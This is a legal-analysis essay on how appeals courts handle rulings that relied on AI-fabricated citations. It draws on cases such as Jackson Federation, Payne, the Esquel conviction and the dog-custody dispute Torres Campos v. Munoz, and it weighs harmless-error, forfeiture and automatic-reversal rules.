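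In October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote to him, Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. According to the Star Herald, he said drafts in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this early draft "should have never been docketed". He still declined to restore the original order, saying he wanted to avoid confusion, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025).

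This explains the first version better than the second. The corrected order, which Wingate issued after the state's warning, still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that no such case exists. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned it that July.

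The Fifth Circuit's decision on 22 October 2026 concerned a later order than the one with the fabrications. As the Associated Press notes in ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), the restraining order came before the preliminary injunction of August 2025, and the appeals court vacated the injunction. The state's lawyers had attacked the injunction on ordinary legal grounds, arguing that Wingate had misread the statute and skipped the analysis courts require before blocking a law on its face, which means in all its applications and not just for the people who sued.

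In his majority opinion, Judge Jerry Smith condemned "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" and found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. He then used about ten pages to tell the next judge how to read the law. The panel said, for example, that the law does not cover student groups or scholarly activities and does not forbid lessons on the civil rights movement or Juneteenth. The panel left open whether the law is constitutional.

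The misread precedents alone would have justified vacating the injunction, since a judge who applies the wrong legal test has to start again. The fabrications mattered most to the choice of a new judge. Appeals courts rarely take a case away from a trial judge, and the Fifth Circuit uses two tests to decide when to do it. Under the first, the court considers whether the judge could put earlier views aside, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and how much work it would waste. Under the second, it asks whether a reasonable observer would doubt the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found that both tests were met. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and ordered the reassignment, so only two judges endorsed the harsh words about AI.

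The exchange at oral argument is more useful for doctrine than the outcome. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. This is the *Kotteakos* question, applied to a judge instead of a jury. The judge's question also puts the burden on the side defending the ruling, although in civil cases the party attacking it normally has to show harm.

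Rob McDuff, for the plaintiffs, replied that Wingate had decided to block the law before anyone wrote the AI draft. If an error is harmless when it did not influence the decision, this is the best answer available, because a draft cannot influence a decision made before it was written. But if the software supplied the reasons afterward, the written opinion does not explain why the plaintiffs won, and a higher court has nothing to review. McDuff's reply also helps the case for a new judge. Smith's opinion suggests that the district court had bent the governing law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda", and a lawyer who says the result was settled before anyone drafted the reasons will have trouble rebutting that.

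McDuff had a stronger argument available, that his clients had done nothing wrong. In *Shahid* and *Payne*, the side that lost its ruling was the one whose lawyer had cited the fake cases. The Mississippi teachers lost an injunction partly because of a law clerk's draft, and once the time for seeking a rehearing runs out, the state can enforce the law against their schools while a new judge starts over. That is a reason for appeals courts to be careful about canceling rulings to punish judges. In *Jackson Federation*, though, the legal errors justified canceling the injunction anyway, because nobody is entitled to keep one that rests on the wrong legal test.

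| Case | Where the false material was | What the appeals court canceled | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* (2025) | Two invented cases in an order that the husband's lawyer apparently drafted | The refusal to reopen the divorce | A new hearing |
| *Payne* (2026) | At least eleven invented or misattributed cases in an order that the prosecutor largely prepared | The denial of a new trial | A new order, which neither side's lawyers may draft |
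| *Jackson Federation* (2026) | Invented parties, quotations and witnesses in a restraining order, and an invented case in its corrected version | A later preliminary injunction | A new judge, with instructions on the law |

### Rulings that judges withdrew themselves

A judge who learns of the error in time can withdraw the ruling without an appeal. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey did so on the day Wingate replaced his restraining order. Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to courts and the parties. He later told Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission.

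Federal judges have wide power to withdraw a ruling while a case is still going on, because Rule 54(b) lets them revise any ruling before the final judgment. That power narrows after the judgment, and once somebody appeals, control over the ruling passes to the higher court. A judge who withdraws a ruling also does not have to decide whether the fake quotations made a difference, only whether the motion should succeed on real law. Christina Frohock, who teaches legal writing at the University of Miami, told The Washington Times (2025) that the usual process is for lawyers to flag a mistake and the court to correct it.

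Charlotin said the errors in Neals's opinion came to light when lawyers in another case tried to cite it as precedent and found that it was wrong. An error that makes no difference between the original parties can still mislead people outside the case, because other courts treat published opinions as evidence of what the law is. Charlotin called the damage to the system from a judge's fabrication "immensely worse". At the time, four of the nearly 250 cases on his tracker involved judges' rulings, by Wingate, Neals, a Georgia court and a court in India. He said there were others in Latin America that he had not been able to track down.

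Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, told the paper that AI errors "aren't just simple mistakes that can be fixed on appeal", because a judge who cites fake cases has failed in a basic duty. She may be right about the duty, but the parties still need to know whether the result should stand.

### Right result, wrong reason

An appeals court may affirm a correct result even if the lower court reached it for a bad reason, which lawyers call affirming on other grounds. In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a correct decision stands although the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter explained that it would be wasteful to send a case back so that a lower court could reinstate a decision it had already made.

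The rule that lets judges affirm on other grounds reaches further than harmless error. Under the harmless-error tests, judges ask what effect a mistake had. Under this rule, they can admit that the mistake produced the ruling and still uphold it, because a separate, sound reason supports the same result. This is the most serious obstacle to getting a ruling canceled for a party who lost because of an invented precedent.

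Frankfurter also set limits. If the result depends on a fact that only a jury could find, and no jury has found it, the appeals court cannot find it instead. *Chenery* concerned a federal agency that had blocked a company's managers from converting their shares in a reorganization. The agency had misread the case law it relied on, and the Supreme Court refused to uphold its order for a better reason because the choice belonged to the agency. Those limits determine when a higher court can correct the reasoning in an AI case and when it has to send the case back.

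A shop owner sues a supplier three years after a faulty delivery, and the trial judge dismisses the suit as too late, citing an invented case for a two-year deadline. The statute does set a two-year deadline, and a real decision applies it to claims like this one. Whether the deadline applies is a pure question of law, which an appeals court decides *de novo*, meaning afresh, giving no weight to the trial judge's opinion. It would have given the invented case no weight even if the case had been real, unless it came from a court whose decisions are binding. The appeals court should affirm, because if it sent the suit back, the trial judge would only correct the citation and dismiss the suit again.

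A small change to the example reverses the answer. Suppose the genuine decision says that the two years run from the day the buyer discovers the fault, and the two sides disagree about when that was. Because the judge relied on the invented case, nobody has decided that factual question, so the appeals court has to vacate and remand. This is probably the most common way a fake citation does real harm in a legal ruling. The fake case leaves out a condition that the true rule contains, so the judge never considers it.

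Affirming has drawbacks even when the only issue is a question of law. If the winning lawyer's only research was asking a chatbot, the appeals judges and their clerks have to find the real authority. The losing party should also have a chance to answer an authority that first appears on appeal, which usually means another round of briefs. And the winner keeps a victory that began with an invented case. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the shop owner's claim was too late whatever the supplier's lawyer cited, and a court can fine the lawyer. But courts may affirm on other grounds and don't have to, and a court that has lost confidence in everything one side has filed can reasonably decline to do that side's research.

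*Payne* illustrates the choice. Whether a trial lawyer was ineffective is partly a question of law, which the Georgia justices review independently. For the facts, such as why the lawyer chose one defense over another, they defer to the trial judge who heard the testimony. Deference makes sense if the judge weighed the evidence. An order that the prosecutor largely wrote, with at least eleven bad citations, is weak evidence that the judge did so. The justices were therefore sensible to demand a new order before reaching the merits, even if they suspected that Payne would eventually lose.

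### Matters of discretion

Trial judges make many rulings that have no single correct answer, such as how much time a parent spends with a child, whether to postpone a trial, how large a penalty should be, and whether to block a law while a lawsuit continues. An appeals court reviews these rulings for abuse of discretion. It asks whether the trial judge applied the right law to facts with some support in the evidence and made a choice that a reasonable judge could make, even if the appeals court would have chosen differently.

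When an appellate court reviews a ruling for abuse of discretion, it examines the judge's own reasons, so a false legal premise is much more damaging. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990) that a trial court necessarily abuses its discretion if it bases a ruling on an erroneous view of the law. The California case *Campos and Munoz* applied the same idea to AI, holding that reliance on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion.

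When a ruling rests on an invented case, the appeals court cannot simply fill in a better reason. In a hypothetical divorce, the judge may order one spouse to pay part of the other's legal fees, and on the evidence any figure from $10,000 to $40,000 would be reasonable. The invented case misleads the judge into thinking that nearly full payment is the norm, so the judge awards $38,000. The appeals court cannot call that figure unreasonable, but a judge who knew the real law might have chosen $15,000. To affirm, the appeals judges would have to pick the number themselves, and by law that is the job of the judge who heard the witnesses.

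So the right-anyway reading of harmless error works well for the shop owner's deadline but not for the legal fees, because there is no right answer to compare the award with. The appeals court must instead ask what this particular judge would have done. The Supreme Court took that approach to sentencing in *Williams v. United States* (1992). If a judge relied on an improper factor, the side defending the sentence must persuade the appeals court that the judge would have imposed the same one without it. The best evidence is what the judge wrote at the time. If the judge wrote that the award would be $38,000 even without any presumption of full payment, and explained why, the appeals court has a basis for affirming it.

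A similar rule applies to findings of fact. *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982) concerned a seniority system alleged to discriminate against Black workers. The Supreme Court said that when a trial judge's findings rest on a mistaken view of the law, the appeals court should send the case back unless the record permits only one answer. That exception is useful in AI cases. If the spouse in the divorce example had no income at all, and the real law forbade any award against someone without income, the only possible award would be zero, and the appeals court would not need to send the case back.

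*Jackson Federation* is hard to classify because a preliminary injunction involves both questions of law and judgments left to the trial judge. The plaintiffs must show that they will probably win and will suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and the judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The meaning of the statute is a question of law, and the Fifth Circuit answered much of it directly. The invented claim that three institutions had already canceled programs bore on harm, the part that a higher court is least able to redo. If Wingate had repeated that claim in the August injunction and read every precedent correctly, the panel could have upheld his reading of the law but would still have had to send the case back so a trial judge could weigh the harm on real evidence.

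Denying a new trial can involve even more personal discretion. Georgia lets a trial judge grant one because the verdict goes strongly against the weight of the evidence, which lawyers call acting as a thirteenth juror. The judge has to weigh the evidence personally, and an appeals court can't do it instead because its members never saw the witnesses. If a defendant asks for a new trial on that ground and the judge signs a prosecutor's draft that uses an invented case to misstate the standard, nobody has exercised that discretion. An appeals court would have to send the motion back even if it was quite sure the defendant was guilty.

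## Whether some AI errors should undo a result without proof of harm

For a short list of errors, nearly all in criminal trials, American courts undo the result without asking whether the error made any difference. The Supreme Court has never put an AI error on that list. In 2026 Abdi Aidid, a law professor, and James Mixon, the managing attorney of a California appeals court, each argued that courts should treat some AI errors the same way.

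### Proved, presumed and conclusive harm

Judges can handle harm in three ways. They can require the party attacking the result to prove harm, as a prisoner must on federal habeas. They can presume harm and let the other side rebut it, which is the effect of *Chapman* for constitutional errors. Or they can conclusively presume harm and undo the result, however strong the rest of the case was. Lawyers call an error structural when courts treat it this last way.

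The modern definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante was in a federal prison in New York when rumors spread that he had killed his stepdaughter in Arizona. Anthony Sarivola, a fellow inmate and paid FBI informant, offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about the killing, and Fulminante confessed. One majority of the justices found the confession coerced. A different majority held that admitting even a coerced confession can be a harmless error. A third found that the error in this trial was not harmless, so Fulminante got a new trial.

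Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court on harmless error, described most constitutional mistakes as "trial error", which happens while the lawyers present the case to the jury and which judges can weigh against the other evidence. A structural defect affects "the framework within which the trial proceeds". Rehnquist's examples were a trial without a defense lawyer, a biased judge, a grand jury that unlawfully excluded people of the defendant's race, a refusal to let defendants represent themselves, and a closed courtroom. Two years later, in *Sullivan*, the Court added a defective definition of reasonable doubt.

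This makes it hard to argue that admitting a deepfake exhibit is a structural error. Few kinds of evidence sway a jury more than a confession, and Rehnquist accepted that a coerced one may be "devastating" to a defendant. But he reasoned that appeals judges will find the error harmful in such cases, so there is no need to abandon the harmless-error test. They can apply the same test to a fabricated recording.

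In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), Justice Anthony Kennedy gave three reasons why some errors can undo a conviction without proof of harm. Some rights, such as the right to represent oneself, protect an interest other than an accurate verdict. Defendants who represent themselves usually do worse, so it makes no sense to ask whether forcing a lawyer on them hurt their chances. Other errors have effects that are too hard to measure. When a judge refuses to let defendants use the lawyer they chose, nobody knows how that lawyer would have run the case. And some errors, such as denying a defendant any lawyer at all, always make the trial fundamentally unfair.

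An argument for undoing a result because of an AI error, without proof of harm, needs at least one of three reasons. The first is that the error violated a right that protects something other than accuracy, as a right to have a human being decide the case would. The second is that the error's effects are too hard to measure, which might be true of a ruling whose reasoning nobody can trace. The third is that the error is always unfair, which fits AI worst because many AI errors are trivial.

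### Aidid's threshold for arbitrary errors

*Harmless AI Error* (Aidid, 2026), which concerns criminal cases, relies mostly on the difficulty of measuring harm. Aidid argues that AI makes different kinds of mistakes than people do, whether or not it is more accurate. Software that converts words to numbers and back does not work as an investigator or a judge does, so people have trouble predicting its errors and sometimes cannot detect them. Courts then struggle to judge how far such an error affected a defendant's rights, and the technology can obscure the constitutional violation itself. Aidid therefore proposes an "AI error threshold" based on arbitrariness, which would separate errors that go through ordinary harmless-error review from those that receive scrutiny close to what courts give structural errors.

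AI does make unfamiliar kinds of errors. A careless lawyer could always misread a case, but inventing one with a plausible name, date and quotation used to take deliberate fraud. The argument that the harm from these errors is therefore hard to measure is weaker, because an error that is hard to detect may be easy to assess once somebody finds it. Anyone could check that the two cases cited in *Shahid* did not exist and see from the order how the judge had used them. The difficulty of detecting AI errors is a better reason to make officials disclose their use of AI than to undo results automatically.

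Much also depends on what "arbitrary" means. Suppose face-matching software names the wrong man because the camera was badly placed, and a program that summarizes police interviews adds a threat no witness mentioned. If an arbitrary error is one with no basis in the evidence, only the invented threat qualifies. If it is one nobody can fully explain, both probably qualify, along with most mistakes by large AI models, and the threshold would leave very few errors for ordinary review. The narrower meaning is more useful, but it would still cover an invented threat in a summary nobody used, which harmed no one.

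Arbitrariness matters more when it affects the decision itself. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed Judge James Michael Shull, who had, among other things, tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. Either answer may have been reasonable, so an appeals court that looked only at the outcome might have found nothing wrong. But the parents were entitled to a judge who thought about the choice. The same objection applies if a judge lets a chatbot choose between two lawful sentences, and evidence that the choice did no harm would not answer it.

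American law already has something close to this principle. In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), a magistrate judge, a judicial officer with limited powers, presided over jury selection in a felony trial without authority from Congress, and the Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat the error as harmless. Sacher's *A Primer on Prejudicial Error*, a guide for California defense lawyers, lists other structural errors that lower federal courts have recognized, including a judge's absence from the trial in *Riley v. Deeds* (1995). While that judge was away, the jurors asked to hear testimony again, and the judge's law clerk took charge and had it read to them. Aidid's proposal is most persuasive for errors like these, where the decision was not made by an official with the power to make it.

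### Mixon's rule for fabricated authority

In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026) proposes a rule that is much easier to apply. Some American courts use "tipsy coachman" as a nickname for affirming on other grounds. Georgia's Supreme Court took it in 1879 from an Oliver Goldsmith poem in which the coachman is drunk but the carriage still gets home.

Mixon thinks this tolerance should not extend to fabricated authority. Appeals judges review how the trial judge got from the law to the result, which is impossible if the decision rests on cases that do not exist. Mixon concludes that California should make fabricated authority reversible *per se*, meaning that appeals courts would reverse automatically, without analyzing prejudice.

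Appeals judges retrace a lower court's reasoning when they review discretionary rulings, but they decide pure questions of law afresh. They can also review a ruling that cites an invented case but does not rest on it. Mixon's argument, which assumes that they always retrace the reasoning, therefore supports a narrower rule that covers only discretionary rulings in which the invented case supplied the legal standard. Courts largely reach that result already.

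California would also be an awkward place to introduce automatic reversal, because its constitution forbids courts to set aside a judgment for a procedural error unless the error caused a miscarriage of justice. In *F.P. v. Monier* (2017), a lawsuit over childhood sexual abuse, the trial judge failed to issue a written explanation that one side had requested and state law required. The California Supreme Court held that even this omission did not automatically require reversal. If giving no explanation can be harmless, it is hard to see why one false citation in an otherwise sound explanation never could be. Mixon could answer that a judge who gives no explanation may still have had good reasons, while an invented case shows that nobody checked the citation.

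Mixon's best practical argument may be that judges excuse too many errors under the prejudice test. Sacher, who writes as an advocate, says appeals courts actually apply a "he's good for it" test, excusing any error if they think the defendant is guilty. An automatic rule would remove that option.

But the rule would also make a strange distinction between fabricated and misattributed authority. A party harmed by a misquoted real case would have to prove that harm, while a party harmed by a nonexistent case would not, although both errors can mislead a judge just as badly.

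Counting citations does not help. If a ruling cites ten real cases and one invented one, the real ones may cover only the court's jurisdiction and other preliminaries, while the invented one settles the only question in dispute. Mixon's phrase "rests on" would distinguish that ruling from one in which the invented case is unnecessary, but the appeals court would then have to study how the judge used the invented case, which is most of the work of a prejudice analysis. The Georgia justices could skip that analysis in *Payne* because they required only a new order.

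### Judges who use a chatbot

If a law clerk drafts a ruling with a chatbot, and the judge then reads the record, checks every citation and rewrites the weak parts, neither proposal gives a reason to undo the ruling. It contains no fabricated authority, and a judge has evaluated all of it. In the United States, the losing party could not easily find out about the draft, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that nobody may question a judge about how he reached a decision. If the check fails, as it did with the restraining order in *Jackson Federation*, the losing party can attack what the order says.

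A harder case comes from Esquel, a town in Argentine Patagonia, where a judge in June 2025 sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into an apartment and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The main evidence was security camera footage. A police officer recognized the man, and an expert found a strong resemblance, although the images did not allow a full comparison. The defense said the man had been at work in another area. It objected that it had not seen records of how the police copied the footage, and that the expert's report was dated after the day set for the examination.

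The judge rejected both objections in part IV of his written judgment. Just above that part was a line that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The defense had not mentioned the line, but the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed it. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

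Judge Martín Zacchino explained most clearly that the judgment did not show whether the software had only tidied the trial judge's own text or had devised the legal answer. The trial judge had not disclosed which program he used, his instructions to it or the information he entered. Judge Carina Estefanía thought he might well have delegated the decision. She relied on the right to a "natural judge", the judge assigned to the case by law in advance. In Kennedy's terms, the appeal judges relied on both an error whose effects they could not measure and a right that does not depend on accuracy.

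The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment five months later, on 13 March 2026, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that annulment requires a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party, and that uncertainty about how a judge wrote a decision does not meet that standard. The court had issued binding AI guidelines for the province's judges, which require human supervision and protect personal data, but it said that breaching them does not invalidate a ruling. It reasoned that appeals courts review the reasons a judge publishes, and that because deliberation is secret, judges need not list the tools they used. A new panel has to decide the defense's original arguments, which the first panel did not address.

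The highest court was right that a line pasted from a chatbot does not prove that the judge delegated the decision, since a judge can decide first and then ask a chatbot to polish the prose. But the court passed over better evidence. Zacchino pointed out in a footnote that part IV described the footage as "presented and reproduced" at the trial, although the prosecution had never played it. The judge could have made that mistake without any software, but he had sat through the trial, so it suggests that he did not read the passage carefully. The mistake also concerns evidence that the defense was challenging. The new panel can treat it as an ordinary factual error and ask what harm it did, which is a firmer basis for a new trial than the chatbot's leftover line.

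Colombia's Constitutional Court had addressed delegation earlier, in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT questions in a case about whether a health insurer must cover the transport and treatment of a boy with autism, and had printed the answers in his decision. The court found no violation of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It said that AI may support a judge but not replace the judge's own reasoning, and it called for guidelines. In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compares this ruling with the Esquel annulment and notes that both courts relied on the natural-judge principle. Unlike the Esquel judge, who had disclosed nothing, the Cartagena judge had disclosed his questions and the answers, so the Constitutional Court could see what role the answers had played.

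Besides raising concerns about delegation, an AI draft can taint a trial by suggesting that the judge has prejudged the case. In Cali, defense lawyers in a sexual abuse case found a draft conviction in the electronic court file during the trial, complete with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the document showed signs of AI, and that Colombia's Supreme Court upheld the defendant's right to due process and an impartial trial. A draft that the judge had typed by hand would have raised the same doubt about impartiality. American courts would not need a new rule for this, since Rehnquist's list already includes a biased judge.

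Asking a chatbot what a word means is much less serious. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". The answer could not have affected the insurance dispute before him, because the court had resolved it on another ground. In a sentencing case later that year, he asked three chatbots ten times each what it means to "physically restrain" someone. The answers varied in wording but shared a core meaning. His method is arbitrary in the sense that the same question can produce different answers, but it is a poor candidate for structural error because he published what he had done, the parties could criticize it, and another court can interpret the word for itself.

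### Jurors who use a chatbot

In *United States v. Lawson* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina threw out cockfighting convictions because a juror had consulted Wikipedia about "sponsor", a word in the definition of the crime. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's definition, because jurors must take the law from the judge.

The court presumed harm, following the Supreme Court's *Remmer v. United States* (1954). During Remmer's trial for tax evasion, a stranger suggested to a juror that he could profit from a verdict in Remmer's favor. The judge asked the FBI to investigate without telling the defense, which learned of it from newspapers after the conviction. The Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about the case is presumed prejudicial. The government may rebut the presumption at a hearing with the defense present, but the burden "rests heavily"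 on it.

Later decisions have blurred this rule. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), a juror had applied for a job with the prosecutor's office during the trial, and the Supreme Court said the remedy is a hearing where the defendant can prove actual bias. In 1993 the Court said the ultimate question is whether the intrusion affected the deliberations and the verdict. Federal appeals courts now disagree about who has the burden of proof. The court that decided *Lawson* still puts it on the government, while the court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee puts it on the defendant. A juror's chatbot search might therefore undo a conviction in Virginia but not in Ohio.

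The harm is hard to prove or disprove, because Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence keeps jurors from testifying about how outside information affected them. Judges therefore estimate how a typical juror would have reacted. They may have better evidence of what a chatbot said than of a whispered remark, because the service often stores the exchange word for word. But the juror's questions may reveal doubts about the case, and the rule also excludes a juror's earlier statements about the deliberations, so a judge might have to admit the chatbot's answer and disregard part of the question.

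The chatbot's answer should decide most of these cases. If a juror asks what "reckless" means and gets a definition that matches the judge's instruction, the government can easily rebut the presumption. If the juror asks about the defendant and the chatbot invents an earlier conviction, rebutting it should be nearly impossible unless the other evidence is overwhelming, because jurors often treat a criminal record as a sign of guilt and the defense had no chance to deny the conviction.

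The most extreme case is a juror who types in the evidence, asks whether the defendant is guilty and votes accordingly. The defendant would have a strong argument that this is not a jury verdict, because one of the twelve votes came from a computer program. But it would be very hard to prove that the program's answer decided the vote, because the juror is not allowed to testify about that. The Supreme Court accepted a similar limit on proof in *Tanner v. United States* (1987), when it refused to consider testimony that jurors had drunk alcohol and used drugs during a trial. A court would probably fall back on the presumption of harm, which the government would have great trouble rebutting here.

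### Arguments against automatic reversal

Courts do not automatically reverse when a human judge misremembers a precedent or confuses two witnesses, and a party harmed by a tired judge has as good a claim as one harmed by a chatbot. Haber (2026) gives a reason to treat AI errors differently. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, he argues that fabricated citations in court filings, government reports and academic papers are systemic contamination rather than separate slips, because professionals put polished but unreliable output into systems of knowledge that assume a human author. This is a good argument for correcting the record and punishing careless lawyers. It is a weaker argument for giving a particular litigant a new trial, because an appeals court can expose the invented case in its opinion and still affirm.

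Detection is a bigger problem for any rule that depends on how a judge wrote a decision. Estefanía admitted that her court would never have discovered the chatbot without the leftover line. AI-detection software is a doubtful substitute. In March 2026 Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), a bulletin from an Argentine legal newspaper, questioned the reliability of such software after Colombia's Supreme Court had used it and rejected an appeal. If AI use alone could annul a ruling, judges who disclosed it would be most at risk, and others would learn to delete the evidence. Mixon's rule largely avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists without knowing who or what wrote the citation.

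A rule against AI use would also be very disruptive where courts have adopted the technology. BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that administrative court judges in Río Negro, the province just north of Chubut, issued 4,373 rulings in the first half of 2026 and used AI for 3,461 of them. A criminal appeals court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, has applied similar reasoning to lawyers. Diario Judicial reported in August 2026 that the court had found that a lawyer wrote an appeal with generative AI and left parts of the exchange in the file. The court held that this was not in itself a ground for annulment, and that the consequences depended on the substance of the arguments and on whether anyone had suffered harm.

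Rules that depend on false content would affect far fewer cases, and the burden they impose would depend on what a court has to redo. Replacing a written order may take a judge a few days, far less time than a new trial. The retrial in Esquel might also have let a guilty defendant go free, because Estefanía would have barred the prosecution from showing the videos it had left out of the first trial. But Wetmore notes that very few of the 200 people in Garrett's study of DNA exonerations had claimed innocence on appeal. Many had complained of errors in evidence or procedure, which courts tested for harmlessness. Automatic reversal for a serious AI error could help people like them, though it would help guilty defendants just as readily. Automatic reversal is therefore easier to defend for written orders than for jury verdicts.

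An automatic rule may also encourage a lawyer who spots an invented case in a draft order to say nothing and raise it only after losing. Courts can remove most of that incentive by requiring a timely objection, as they already do for structural errors. At Kentel Weaver's murder trial, court officers kept his mother and her minister out of the crowded courtroom during jury selection, and his lawyer did not object. Years later, Weaver argued that the lawyer had been ineffective. SCOTUSblog's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* records that the Supreme Court ruled against him seven to two. Because he had raised the closure so late, he had to show a reasonable probability of a different outcome or a fundamentally unfair trial, and he had shown neither.

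In March 2026, a month after Mixon's article appeared, a California appeals court took a similar approach to fabricated authority in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over shared custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited nonexistent cases. The other side's lawyer did not notice and gave the judge a proposed order that cited them too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that the court held the objection to the fake cases forfeited and let the order stand. If Mixon's rule had no exception for late objections, the court would have had to give a new hearing to the side whose own lawyer put the invented cases before the judge.

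## Errors that nobody objected to

In the California dog-custody case, the appeals court agreed that the trial court had made a serious mistake, but the man who raised it lost because he did so too late. Under the rule of *forfeiture*, a party who does not object to an error in time loses the right to raise it on appeal. *Waiver* means giving up a right on purpose. A lawyer who never notices that a case is invented forfeits the objection, while one who notices and tells the judge to rely on the case anyway waives it. Appeals courts are much less willing to help after a waiver.

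Forfeiture exists mainly to save work. If a lawyer points out at the hearing that a cited case does not exist, the judge can disregard it in a minute. If the lawyer first points it out on appeal, both sides have to write briefs, several more judges have to study the file, and the trial judge may have to hold the hearing again. The rule also removes the temptation to save an objection for appeal in case the client loses.

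The federal rules of civil and criminal procedure protect a party who had no opportunity to object when the judge ruled. So if a fake case first appears in an opinion drafted by the judge's chambers, the losing party can usually still raise the error for the first time on appeal, although asking the judge to reconsider would be quicker. Forfeiture is mainly a risk when the fake case was already in an opponent's brief or a proposed order, where the losing party could have checked it.

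### The fight over Kyra

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in July 2022, and the judgment did not mention pets. Two years later Torres asked the family court in San Diego for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. Munoz replied that he had a history of harassing her and that she relied on the dog for emotional support. Her cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free.

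Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer citing two decisions, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, for the idea that custody should depend on the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved. Munoz cited *Twigg* again in a declaration to the court. *Twigg* does not exist, and the page reference Bonar gave for it belongs to a criminal case. There is a real 1986 case called *Teegarden*, but it concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. Munoz had read about *Twigg* in a Reddit article on pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale.

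Torres's lawyer answered the declaration without noticing that *Twigg* was fake. In September 2024 a court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard both parties, granted no visits, and told Torres's lawyer to draft the order. The draft cited both cases as the law on pet custody, and the court approved it.

Torres appealed, but his side never filed an opening brief. The appeals court dismissed the case in August 2025 and refused his first request to revive it. His second request, made about a year after the hearing, was the first time his lawyer said that the two cases were invented. Bonar insisted that both were "valid, published precedents" and accused the other side of incompetence. She also supplied a false decision date and further false references for *Twigg*. When the court demanded a copy of the decision, she admitted that there was none, and at oral argument she conceded that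 AI tools might have given her some of the false information.

The appeals court revived the case and decided it on 5 March 2026. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of seminar papers, reprints the opinion. Justice Martin Buchanan had "no difficulty" concluding that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases. His reasoning follows the influence reading of harmless error. He wrote that the invented decisions "may have influenced the weight" the lower court gave to the parties' stability, but he did not say that considering stability was improper or that the commissioner had reached the wrong result.

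Torres lost anyway, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected before the court signed it. The justices were confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. They could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because that would have excused his lawyer's failure to verify the citations. They also fined Bonar.

His other argument, that California courts should weigh a list of factors in pet cases, failed because the appeals court could not tell what he had argued at the hearing. There was no transcript, and he had not put together an agreed summary instead.

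Without the transcript, it is also unclear whether the commissioner mentioned the two fake cases aloud, and Bonar could not remember whether anyone had argued them. If the commissioner relied on them, Torres's lawyer was right to record them in the draft, though she should have checked them and warned the court. If the lawyer added them to fill out the order, they may have played no part in the decision, and Torres would have deserved to lose even without forfeiture.

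### Who should have checked

One argument against applying forfeiture to fake citations is that lawyers used to be able to assume an opponent's precedents existed, even if the opponent had misread them. A lawyer short of time could therefore concentrate on the argument. Another is that a lawyer who does not know a case is fake is not saving an objection for later, so there is no gamesmanship to deter.

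Invented law also harms people other than the party who failed to object. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) uses the fight over Kyra to show how fake cases come to look legitimate as they pass through genuine legal documents. Bonar, the lawyer who first cited *Twigg*, told the appeals court she had assumed that citations in the trial court's official record had already been vetted, so a judge's signature had made the fake case look real even to her.

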